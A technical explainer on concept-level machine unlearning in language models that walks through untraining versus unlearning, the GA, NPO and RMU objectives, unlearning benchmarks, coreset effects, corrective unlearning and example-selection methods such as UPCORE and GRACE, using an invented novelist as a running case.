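# Unlearning a Concept from a Few Examples, and Whether the Forgetting Carries Over to Reworded Questions

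## Unlearning a concept from a few examples

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the effect of some of its training data, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. The field began with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation grants people a "right to be forgotten", and a company that has trained a model on someone's data needs a way to honour it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers on language models alone, and the targets now include copyrighted novels, social biases and knowledge useful for building weapons. Often the target is a concept, meaning a whole body of knowledge or behaviour, such as everything a model can tell about one person. Concept-level unlearning tries to remove all of it using only a few examples.

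A novelist who wants a language model to forget him might give the developer his name and three questions about himself, with the answers. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors for such experiments, so that researchers know exactly which texts a model learned about each one from. Each invented author has 20 question-answer pairs. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, has a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother, and a model fine-tuned on the pairs (trained further on them after its general training) repeats this when asked. In an example from Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk's *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a model that never saw his entry answers just as fluently that his father was a doctor and his mother a military officer. So a model that has forgotten him may still answer by guessing.

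The unlearning method uses the name and the three questions as anchor examples to identify which concept the novelist means. The model also learned from seventeen other pairs about him, which stay in the training data, and people will ask about him in wordings that appear in none of the twenty.

Developers usually handle such a request by turning it into a list of texts. Qiu and colleagues describe this as reducing an entity-level request to a sample-level one. The list is the forget set, the examples on which the method trains the model to suppress its knowledge. A retain set holds examples of what the model should keep. Qiu and colleagues divide it into a neighbour set, close in subject to the target (other novelists, say), and a world set of general knowledge. Most methods then minimise a sum of two losses:

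$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model does worse on the forget set. The retain loss falls as the model does better on the retain set or stays closer to its old behaviour there, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Papers differ in which loss they multiply by $\lambda$. Shkabrii and colleagues multiply the forget loss, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger forgetting, the reverse of its meaning in the formula above.

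This objective doesn't include the novelist's other seventeen pairs. If the model forgets them too, it is because changing the weights to lower performance on three questions happens to lower it on related ones.

### Untraining and unlearning

Whether the model should forget the seventeen pairs depends on the developer's goal, and the word "unlearning" has been used for two different goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate problems, each with its own standard of success.

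Let $D$ be the training data, $A$ the training procedure and $S$ the listed examples. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so $A(D)$ is a distribution over possible models and not a single one. Untraining $S$ means producing a model like one retrained on everything except $S$, written $A(D \setminus S)$. The formal version, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Neel and colleagues, borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can show in a result. If $U$ is the method's output, then for every set $R$ of possible weights:

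$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, so nobody could tell from the weights whether the developer had retrained or taken the shortcut. Larger values allow the distributions to differ more.

Unlearning uses a different reference model. Let $S_{\text{full}}$ be the set of all examples in $D$ that express the concept, so $S \subseteq S_{\text{full}}$. An unlearning method receives only $S$, but its output should be indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any examples of the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch of a definition and do not specify how to measure closeness. The two problems coincide when $S = S_{\text{full}}$. Some papers call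 the problem "few-shot" unlearning when $S$ is very small compared with $S_{\text{full}}$, as it is in the novelist's request.

How far apart the two references lie depends on what each example contributed to training. Self-influence, which the literature also calls memorisation, is the probability that a model gets example $i$ right when training includes it, minus the same probability when training leaves it out:

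$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

A picture of a cat labeled "chair" has high self-influence. If models trained on it output "chair" for that picture 98 times in 100, and models trained without it do so once in 100, its self-influence is 0.97. An ordinary cat picture with the right label has self-influence near zero, because models can learn to label it correctly from the other cat pictures. The cross-influence of example $i$ on another example $j$ is how much leaving $i$ out of training changes the model's chance of getting $j$ right.

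Suppose one of the novelist's three questions asks about his father's job, and one of the pairs he did not hand over explains how his father's flower shop shaped his books. Leaving the question about the job out of training makes little difference, because the model can learn from the other pair that the father was a florist. That question therefore has low self-influence, and the perfectly untrained model can still answer it.

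Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the point with a drawing of a dataset of shapes. The original model predicts every shape correctly, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star, which had few others like it. If the model instead unlearns the behaviour "being a circle or a star", it fails on all circles and stars, including those outside the forget set, and still predicts the remaining shapes correctly.

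A method can untrain the listed examples perfectly and still leave the concept intact. In the extreme case, every listed example has low self-influence and low cross-influence, and untraining them correctly means leaving the model unchanged. Examples with high self-influence and low cross-influence can be untrained without affecting anything else. Untraining damages predictions beyond the list only when cross-influence is also high. If a model was trained with differential privacy, which limits how much it can memorise from any one example, untraining a single example requires no change to the model, but unlearning the concept behind that example would require a large one.

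The choice of reference also determines which tests make sense. A membership inference attack, an attempt to work out whether a given text was in a model's training data, is an established check on untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that it is the wrong check for unlearning when it covers only the listed texts, since it may detect no trace of them in a model that still knows the subject well. Confusing untraining with unlearning also causes practical problems, because methods that work when a developer lists all of the bad data can fail badly when the developer knows only part of it.

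The paper argues that the field's existing terms, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", don't settle this distinction because nobody has defined them precisely. Giving a method a list of examples may change nothing, remove only those examples, or remove a whole subject, and it is unclear whether "data unlearning" describes the input or the result. This seems right, and it matters in the novelist's case because he provides data but his request concerns a concept.

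The definition has weaknesses, several of which Triantafillou and colleagues point out. It requires an $S_{\text{full}}$ whose boundary someone could in principle draw. That is plausible for one author but not for a general capability such as edge detection in images, which may grow out of many different examples with no natural boundary around them, and they leave such cases out of scope. A partial list of examples also fails to determine the concept. Three questions about Al-Kuwaiti fit both "this author" and "novelists' families", so something besides the examples has to settle which is meant. A name helps, and a developer could also write the concept out as triplets of subject, relation and object. Finally, nobody outside a few companies knows what the training data of a large language model contains, so the forget set may include texts the model was never trained on, and the definition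 would have to be extended to cover them.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Three forget losses recur throughout the literature, and Shkabrii and colleagues still used all three as baselines in November 2026. The simplest is gradient ascent (GA). Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. GA runs this backwards on the forget set $D_f$ by minimising the average log-probability of the answers:

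$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the optimisation on those examples, which is meant to bring the model close to one that never trained on them. But the loss is the logarithm of the answer's probability, which has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran GA on TOFU, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, general performance dropped quickly towards zero, and the model ended up writing gibberish. In the easiest TOFU task, which removes two authors, GA worked best at the sixth training step, but the best step varied between cases with no pattern that would let a developer predict when to stop.

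Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It comes from a method for training models on human preferences, which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. NPO keeps the rejected half and treats each answer in the forget set as rejected:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

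The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The 1 inside the logarithm makes the difference: the loss cannot fall below zero. The gradient of NPO is the gradient of GA multiplied, for each example, by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

Suppose the original model gives the florist answer a probability of 0.5. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the weight is 1 and NPO has the same gradient as GA. With $\beta = 1$, when the probability has fallen to 0.01, the weight is $0.02 / 0.51$, or about 0.04.

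| Probability of the answer | GA loss | NPO loss (β = 1) | NPO weight (β = 1) | NPO weight (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.70 |

GA's weight would be 1 in every row. The last column shows that a small $\beta$ brings NPO close to GA, and the two gradients become identical as $\beta$ goes to zero. A large $\beta$ avoids this but can weaken the unlearning too early on long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word-pieces in which a model writes. If each of 20 tokens becomes half as likely, the whole answer becomes about a million times less likely. With $\beta = 1$ the weight is then almost zero, even though each token is still half as likely as before. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight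 is still 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the simple case of logistic regression with forget examples that barely overlap, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only to its logarithm under NPO. Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter language model were consistent with this. They judged forgetting by a statistical test of whether the unlearned model resembles a retrained one, counting a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. For 10 forgotten authors, only variants of NPO passed. For 20, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Adding the retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a weight of about 2, and they conjecture that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

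These results don't show that NPO removes a concept, because the forget set contained all the question-answer pairs about the authors, so untraining and unlearning had the same target. Lowering the probability of one answer must also raise the probability of something else, and Triantafillou and colleagues cite evidence that after GA or NPO, some of that probability goes to paraphrases of the answer the model was meant to forget. They treat it as an open question whether NPO is an untraining or an unlearning method.

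Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answers alone and works on the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer computes from a text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, draw a random vector $u$ of length 1, fix it, and train the model so that its activations on every token $t$ of a forget text move towards a scaled copy of that vector:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

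$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{orig}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $M_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is the same activation in the frozen original, $|x|$ is the number of tokens, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $c$ is a number that sets the size of the target. Later layers can extract little useful information from their input, so the answer is wrong. Only the chosen layer and the two before it need updating. The method needs only text on the subject, not questions and answers.

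This suited Li and colleagues' goal of "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". They trained on biology papers and on documents from the software site GitHub, never on the test questions. In Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on four-choice questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in biosecurity and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. The forgetting extended beyond the training texts, though "limited" here means a collection of research papers, not three questions. It also went too far, sharply lowering scores on introductory virology and computer security.

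The mathematics gives a reason to expect such spillover. Shkabrii and colleagues split the RMU forget loss into a part that moves the average activation to the target and a part that pulls the activations together. If every activation reaches the target, the layers above receive the same input for the novelist's father as for his mother, so the model has to answer both questions alike. In a test with 1,024 invented people, the model had to forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their university majors. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to chance, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. Losing the majors is damage if the goal is to remove one fact, but it is closer to what is wanted if the goal is to remove the whole person. The test does not show, however, that RMU would remove everything about a person or leave other people unaffected.

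### What "anchor" means

Papers on unlearning use "anchor" for largely unrelated things. An anchor example identifies the concept to remove, such as the novelist's name or one of his three questions.

Some papers instead use "anchor" for the concept that takes the target's place, but "replacement concept" is clearer. The replacement concept defines how the model should behave after unlearning, while an anchor example identifies what it should unlearn. For example, a developer might train the model to treat Al-Kuwaiti as it would treat any unknown novelist. Qiu and colleagues describe a family of similar methods that swap the target's name for unrelated entities in the training text, then train the model to match the resulting predictions.

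"Anchor" can also mean a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the original model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in NPO and $M_{\text{orig}}$ in RMU's retain loss. RMU uses this copy to keep the model close to the original on the retain set, while NPO uses it to measure how far the probability of a forgotten answer has already fallen. The reference model is different from the retrained model in the definitions of untraining and unlearning, which is a standard for judging the result and is usually too expensive to build for a large language model.

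### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from four public test collections. TOFU contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and its tasks require a model to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without revealing it. MUSE tests whether a model can still reproduce or answer questions about BBC news articles and Harry Potter books that it should have forgotten. *RWKU* (2024) targets 200 famous people from Wikipedia. It has 13,131 fill-in-the-blank, question-answer and adversarial probes of what the model still knows about them, and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge.

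TOFU and WMDP differ in how well they fit the novelist's request. TOFU in its standard form gives the method every pair about each author, so a method can score well through untraining alone. To test whether it can learn the target from a few examples, an experimenter has to withhold some pairs. TOFU does allow a fair comparison with a retrained model, because repeating the fine-tuning on 200 short biographies takes little compute. WMDP keeps its test questions separate from the forget texts, but it has no retrained model for comparison and uses random guessing as the target.

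RWKU comes closest to a request that names a person, but its choice of people is debatable. Its designers picked celebrities because many language models demonstrably contain knowledge about them. Maini and colleagues had doubted that it makes sense to forget a former president or a pop star, who appears throughout the training data, and expected real requests to come from private individuals mentioned in only a few documents. If they are right about who will ask, celebrities are harder cases than those likely to arise under the law. A few examples also cover a smaller share of the training data about a celebrity than about a private individual.

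## How many examples are needed and which to choose

Unlearning can work with far fewer examples than current benchmarks provide. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut the forget sets of WMDP and MUSE to a random 5%, and in most cases the models forgot about as much as they did with the whole set. A subset that works this well is called a coreset, a term from research on training image classifiers with less data.

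### The coreset effect

The main experiment used RMU to unlearn the biosecurity part of WMDP from Zephyr-7B. The "full" forget set was only the first 600 of the benchmark's roughly 25,000 articles, as in the standard recipe. Pal and colleagues scored unlearning effectiveness as 100 minus the model's percentage of correct answers on the WMDP questions. The target on this scale is 75, the score for random guessing.

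The original model scored 35.35. Unlearning with all 600 articles raised this to 69.46, and unlearning with 30 articles drawn at random raised it to 72.03, averaged over five draws. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 58.48% to 57.48% with the full set and to 56.69% with the 30 articles. NPO and the cybersecurity questions gave similar results:

| Method and subject | Before | Full forget set | Random 10% | Random 5% |
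|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 35.35 | 69.46 | 72.43 | 72.03 |
| NPO, biosecurity | 35.35 | 74.11 | 74.50 | 72.47 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 55.51 | 73.57 | 73.96 | 73.32 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 55.51 | 68.19 | 68.21 | 67.19 |

A small subset of the articles (a coreset) matches the full set only when the model makes more passes over it. RMU normally makes one pass (an epoch) over the 600 articles. Pal and colleagues made 20 passes over 30 articles and 100 passes over 6, so the model processed 600 articles each time, counting repeats. The six-article coreset, 1% of the full set, needed more than 70 passes to catch up with the full set. A coreset therefore reduces the work of collecting texts but saves little computing.

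Careful selection hardly improved on chance. Pal and colleagues tried three scoring methods:

- GraNd ranks articles by the size of the gradients they produce during unlearning.
- Moderate groups articles by the model's internal representations and picks those at a typical distance from the centre of their group.
- Min-K% Prob picks the articles that the model seems to have memorised best, judging by the probability of each article's least likely tokens.

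With RMU and 5% of the biosecurity articles, the three selection methods scored 72.59, 73.78 and 69.48. Random selection scored 72.03 with a standard deviation of 1.78, so the differences are about what we would expect between random draws.

To find out why so few articles suffice, Pal and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to mark every word related to biology, chemistry or disease in a subset of the articles. They deleted all the other words and ran RMU for 300 passes on the remaining keywords. This achieved most, but not all, of the unlearning that the subset's full text did. A random 5% of the articles also contains about 14% of the keywords in the full set, because the same terms recur across articles. RMU may therefore need little more than a subject's vocabulary to suppress it. The keyword experiment used only RMU, so it is unclear whether this also explains the results with NPO.

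Results on MUSE were less consistent. On the Harry Potter books, RMU with a random 5% of the set lowered the model's score on questions about the books from 58.32 to 19.37, about as much as with the full set (18.72), and preserved more of the model's other knowledge. On the BBC news articles, the same score averaged 12.95 with a standard deviation of 17.17, so the result depended heavily on which articles were drawn.

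One of the news results bears on the difference between untraining and unlearning. NPO with 10% of the articles lowered the score on questions about them from 62.93 to 42.30. A membership inference attack, however, detected the articles about as easily as before: the leakage score was −99.58, against −98.71 for the original model and zero for a retrained one. The model had lost some of the knowledge and kept the traces of the texts. (NPO with the full set overshot to 107.40, which is no closer to a retrained model.)

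Unlearning on a coreset instead of the full set made little difference to one kind of attack. When Pal and colleagues added optimised strings of characters to the questions to draw out the hidden answers, unlearning effectiveness fell by 21.75 points for the model unlearned on the full set and by 20.74 for the one unlearned on 5%. To test relearning, they took models that had unlearned biosecurity with NPO and fine-tuned them on up to 600 school mathematics problems. Models unlearned on a small subset recovered the biosecurity knowledge faster and more fully than the one unlearned on everything. Other combinations of subject and fine-tuning data did not always show this gap. Pal and colleagues think relearning can overpower the unlearning when the new data outnumber the coreset.

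They also suspect that the coreset effect is due as much to the benchmarks as to the methods. Articles on one subject are correlated, so a small part of the forget set contains much of the information in the rest. They expect that the effect might diminish significantly with independent examples. The keyword experiment supports this suspicion.

Question-answer pairs about one person probably overlap less than 600 papers on biosecurity do. Only a few of Al-Kuwaiti's twenty pairs are likely to mention the florist, and a 5% sample would be a single pair. Pal and colleagues left out TOFU because its statistical test separates good methods poorly, so their results don't show that one pair about a person can stand in for the other nineteen.

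### Partly discovered corrupted data

Research on corrupted training data seems to suggest the opposite. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) considered the case where developers learn after training that someone has tampered with their data, but can identify only some of the tampered examples. In one experiment they added a small white patch to 500 photographs, 1% of the training set, and labelled all of them "class zero". The model learned to answer "class zero" whenever an image contained the patch.

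If the developer finds all 500 photographs, retraining without them solves the problem. But when the developer had found fewer than 80%, retraining brought no improvement, because a hundred patched photographs were enough to teach the model the rule again. Most of the methods that need less computation also train on the remaining data, and they failed in the same way. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still reported that existing methods degrade rapidly below 80%.

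One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the patch rule with only 10% of the photographs. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. A few weights were about 800 times as important for the patched photographs as for the others, so the method could single them out. However, accuracy on unaffected photographs fell by 8.94 percentage points, from 90.52% to 81.58%. The method failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. That confusion involved many weights, none of which was even 200 times as important for the mislabelled photographs as for the others.

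Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain much of this with two properties of the corrupted data: the discovery rate, which is the share the developer has found, and regularity, which is how much the corrupted examples have in common. Regularity is low for random labelling errors, higher for swapped cat and dog labels, and highest for patched photographs. The model learns only one wrong label from a randomly mislabelled photograph left in the retain set, but from a patched photograph it learns a rule that applies to every other patched photograph. Retraining therefore fails most abruptly on highly regular corruption.

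The paper's own method, REM, is based on the assumption that training on the retain set will reintroduce the corruption, so it tries to control where in the network this happens. REM adds new neurons to the trained network, then uses NPO to remove the known corrupted examples from the original part. Next, it trains on all the data to repair the damage, sending every known corrupted example through the same path in the new neurons, which directs the corruption into that path. Finally, it deletes the new neurons.

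Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on a small image classifier with 1,000 corrupted photographs. They measured how often the model gave the true label for a corrupted photograph, averaging over the three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%. Without unlearning, it did so 35% of the time. Retraining raised this to 54%, NPO to 65% and REM to 81%. NPO did better than retraining while using only the forget set.

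These findings are compatible with the coreset effect because the two groups of experiments treat the unlisted examples differently. Goel and colleagues left them in the retain set, and most of the methods trained on them. Pal and colleagues dropped the other 570 articles and took their retain texts from elsewhere, so their training did not reteach the model biosecurity. The standards of success also differ, since a model can pass the WMDP test by guessing, while the image classifier had to recover the right answer.

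Regularity may help to explain both results. When examples share a pattern, a few of them can be enough to remove it or to teach it again. Selective Synaptic Dampening needed only 10% of the patched photographs to remove the rule, and retraining needed only 20% to restore it. Extending this to language models is only an analogy, since none of these studies ran the same comparison on one.

It does suggest a risk for the novelist. If the developer uses the rest of the training data as the retain set, the method will train the model on the other seventeen question-answer pairs about the novelist while also training it to forget him. A developer who can't find those pairs would do better to take the retain set from texts that are unlikely to mention him.

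### Unlearning with no retained data

Another way to avoid contaminated retain data is to use no retain data. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved that an unlearning method given only the trained model and the forget set cannot work for every learning algorithm if the result has to match a model retrained without the forget set.

The simplest example is a program that learns a threshold by returning the smallest number with a positive label. Suppose the positive numbers are 3 and 5 in one dataset and 3 and 90 in another. The program returns 3 for both and doesn't keep the 5 or the 90. If someone then asks to delete the 3, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. But a forget-only method gets the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right.

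The proof uses this to limit how closely any such method can match retraining. Let $T$ be the distribution of the method's output, which is the same for both datasets. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the distributions it should match, where $Q_i$ is the distribution of the method's output when it starts from the $i$-th retrained model and has nothing to forget. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be non-overlapping regions of models around the first and second retrained models, and let $u$ be the probability that a model drawn from $Q_i$ lands outside $B_i$. A useful method should hardly change a model when there is nothing to forget, so its $u$ is small.

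Radić and colleagues measure the mismatch between $T$ and each $Q_i$ by a quantity called the Rényi divergence, which has an order $\alpha > 1$, and require it to be at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = (\alpha - 1)/\alpha$, this requirement implies

$$T(\text{outside } B_i) \le e^{\gamma\varepsilon} u^{\gamma}$$

An output can't lie in both regions at once, so $T$ must miss at least one of them with probability $1/2$ or more. It follows that

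$$\tfrac{1}{2} \le e^{\gamma\varepsilon} u^{\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \log\frac{1}{u} - \frac{\log 2}{\gamma}$$

For $\alpha = 2$ and $u = 0.001$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 5.5, which is a weak guarantee. The more reliably the method leaves a model unchanged when there is nothing to forget, the larger $\varepsilon$ must be. For hard-margin support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, Radić and colleagues showed that no useful forget-only method can guarantee a single finite $\varepsilon$ for all datasets, even when each request deletes only one example.

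A model could avoid this problem by storing more information about its training data. The threshold program stores about $\log(N/n)$ bits about a dataset of $n$ numbers from a range of size $N$. To support requests to delete up to $m$ numbers, it would have to store on the order of $m \log(N/n)$ bits. If $N/n$ is 1,024 and $m$ is 100, ordinary learning stores 10 bits, while near-exact forget-only unlearning needs about 1,000. The difference is even greater for ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line. On one family of datasets, the fitted coefficients are always zero, but a forget-only method still has to store an amount of information that grows with the size of the dataset.

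Radić and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't rule out forget-only methods that succeed on particular models and requests. Large language models memorise a good deal of their training data, and nobody yet knows whether an unlearning method could use this memorised data in the required way. The theorem also concerns untraining, which the WMDP test doesn't measure. Thirty articles can be enough to pass that test even if they reveal little about what a retrained model would be like. Pal and colleagues also used retain texts.

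### Pruning the forget set to protect other knowledge

On WMDP, a random subset of the forget set produces nearly as much forgetting as the full set, so better selection has little room to improve forgetting. Selection may matter more for how much other knowledge the model keeps. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) looked for properties of a forget set that predict damage to other knowledge. They made sets of questions from Wikipedia articles, unlearned them one topic at a time and compared the damage with several measurements of each set.

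Models lost more general usefulness when the questions were scattered widely in their internal representations. This scatter, measured as the variance of the model's hidden states, was the best predictor of the damage. The model's confidence in its answers and the similarity of the gradients did not correlate strongly with the damage.

UPCORE therefore removes the outliers before unlearning begins. It runs each question through the model and records the second-to-last layer's activations at the final token. It then fits an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that treats each question's activations as a point and repeatedly splits the points at random values of randomly chosen coordinates. Outliers are the points that end up alone after few splits because they are far from the others. UPCORE drops the most extreme 10%, and any unlearning method can then be run on the rest. If nineteen questions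 concern a novelist's life and books and the twentieth concerns the tax law of his home city, UPCORE would probably drop the twentieth.

Patil and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with facts that have one-word answers. They grouped the facts into seven topics, used one topic as the retain set and unlearned the other six separately. Their baselines were the complete forget set and a random subset of the same size as UPCORE's. They scored answers by ROUGE, which measures the overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the results after ten epochs of gradient ascent, including those on neighbouring questions:

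| Forget set | Forgotten facts (lower is better) | Neighbouring questions | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Complete | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

All three sets produced nearly complete forgetting, but UPCORE preserved much more of the model's overall usefulness. It helped much less on the neighbouring questions, where the score still fell from 0.820 to 0.190.

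Such comparisons depend on when training stops, because forgetting and damage grow together. Patil and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores against forgetting over the whole run and measured the area under the curve. For neighbouring questions, UPCORE raised the area from 0.568 to 0.608 with gradient ascent and from 0.237 to 0.319 with NPO. When they reworded the forgotten questions, the gain was small (0.431 to 0.449). Pruning more than 10% did not help further, as the curves dipped at 20% and stayed roughly level from 30% to 50%.

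The models also forgot most of the facts that UPCORE had pruned. The ROUGE score on these facts fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, 0.231 with NPO and 0.127 with training to answer "I don't know". For facts left out at random, the scores fell to 0.022, 0.206 and 0.169. This is direct evidence that forgetting can reach facts outside the forget set, and these facts were short and separate, unlike the long articles in WMDP. But the forget set contained the other 90% of the topic, which is far easier than having three questions out of twenty. Random pruning also transferred slightly better than UPCORE in two of the three cases, so UPCORE's benefit is protecting other knowledge.

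### Finding more examples from a few seeds

UPCORE prunes an existing list of examples. The novelist has provided only three questions, so the developer may have to search a large collection for more examples. *GRACE*, a method from Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), searches for them and also chooses the retain set.

GRACE selects examples by their gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights, so training on examples with similar gradients tends to teach the model similar things. GRACE compresses each gradient to a short list of numbers by random projection, averages the gradients of the seed examples to get a forget direction $g_f$, and ranks every text in the collection by how closely its gradient $g_x$ aligns with $g_f$. The top few hundred texts become candidates.

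GRACE builds a small set of these candidates whose weighted gradients add up to $g_f$. It picks the example that best matches $g_f$, works out how much of $g_f$ that example accounts for, and then looks for the best match to the remainder. The weights can't be negative, which keeps out examples that would work against the forgetting. If two texts describe the father's flower shop in nearly the same words, then once GRACE has picked one, the other accounts for little of the remainder, so the next pick will probably concern something else about the novelist.

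To choose the retain set, GRACE first removes the forget direction from the gradient of every text outside the candidate pool:

$$g_x^{\perp} = g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f \rVert^2}\, g_f$$

It sorts the results into clusters and picks ten representative examples from each, so that a common type of text does not crowd out the others.

Bushipaka and colleagues mixed 100 examples about Harry Potter into about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 questions on biosecurity into 20,000 medical ones. They gave each method 10 of the Harry Potter examples or 20 of the biosecurity questions and tested whether it could find the rest. One baseline searched for texts with similar embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Another baseline, RASLIK, ranked texts one by one by gradient similarity and used the least similar as the retain set.

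With Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE found 82% of the remaining biosecurity questions, RASLIK 62% and the embedding search 56%. On Harry Potter, GRACE found 47%, RASLIK 29% and the embedding search 48%. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that the wording of Harry Potter texts is distinctive enough for an embedding search to do well. For a novelist with an unusual name, a text search that takes little compute might work just as well.

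Better retrieval made almost no difference to forgetting. Bushipaka and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the mixed collections, applied four unlearning methods, and scored forgetting from 0 to 1 on the complete hidden set, including the examples that the search had missed. For each method, the average scores under the three selections differed by at most 0.012, and all were 0.95 or higher. So models forgot the Harry Potter examples even when more than half of them were missing from the forget set.

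This looks like another coreset effect, but damage to the model may account for part of it. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. With examples from the embedding search, it scored a perfect 1.000 on forgetting, but Llama's usefulness afterward was only 0.21 out of 1. A model this damaged would fail many questions even if it hadn't forgotten their subject specifically.

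The choice of examples affected how much other knowledge the models retained. GRACE gave the highest usefulness in six of eight combinations of model and unlearning method. With GradDiff on Llama, GRACE scored 0.46 and RASLIK scored 0.30. Most gains were much smaller, and the scores often varied by 0.1 or more around their averages.

GRACE's choices of forget and retain examples both contributed. When Bushipaka and colleagues kept GRACE's retain set but used RASLIK's forget set, usefulness fell from 0.57 to 0.55 on biosecurity and from 0.48 to 0.45 on Harry Potter. When they skipped the step that removes the forget direction, usefulness rose slightly, but one unlearning method forgot less, and its forgetting score fell from 0.95 to 0.91 on biosecurity. This is possibly because retain examples close to the target teach the model the target again, as the patched photographs did.

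GRACE assumes that the seed examples point in one coherent direction, and Bushipaka and colleagues advise splitting a mixed request into several. Three questions about a man's father, his prizes and his prose style may not share much of a direction, so it is unclear how well GRACE would work for unlearning everything about a person.

### From a request to a forget set

In GRACE's experiments, each text either belonged to the target or didn't, but real training data is less clearly divided. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing particular songs and books. The requester names the work, and the developer has to find the relevant text. The paper's benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books.

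Jha and colleagues found passages from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training collection. Across the sources they examined, its lyrics appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. About 20% of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched documents in a collection that predates the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A developer who removes only the official lyrics would miss most of this material.

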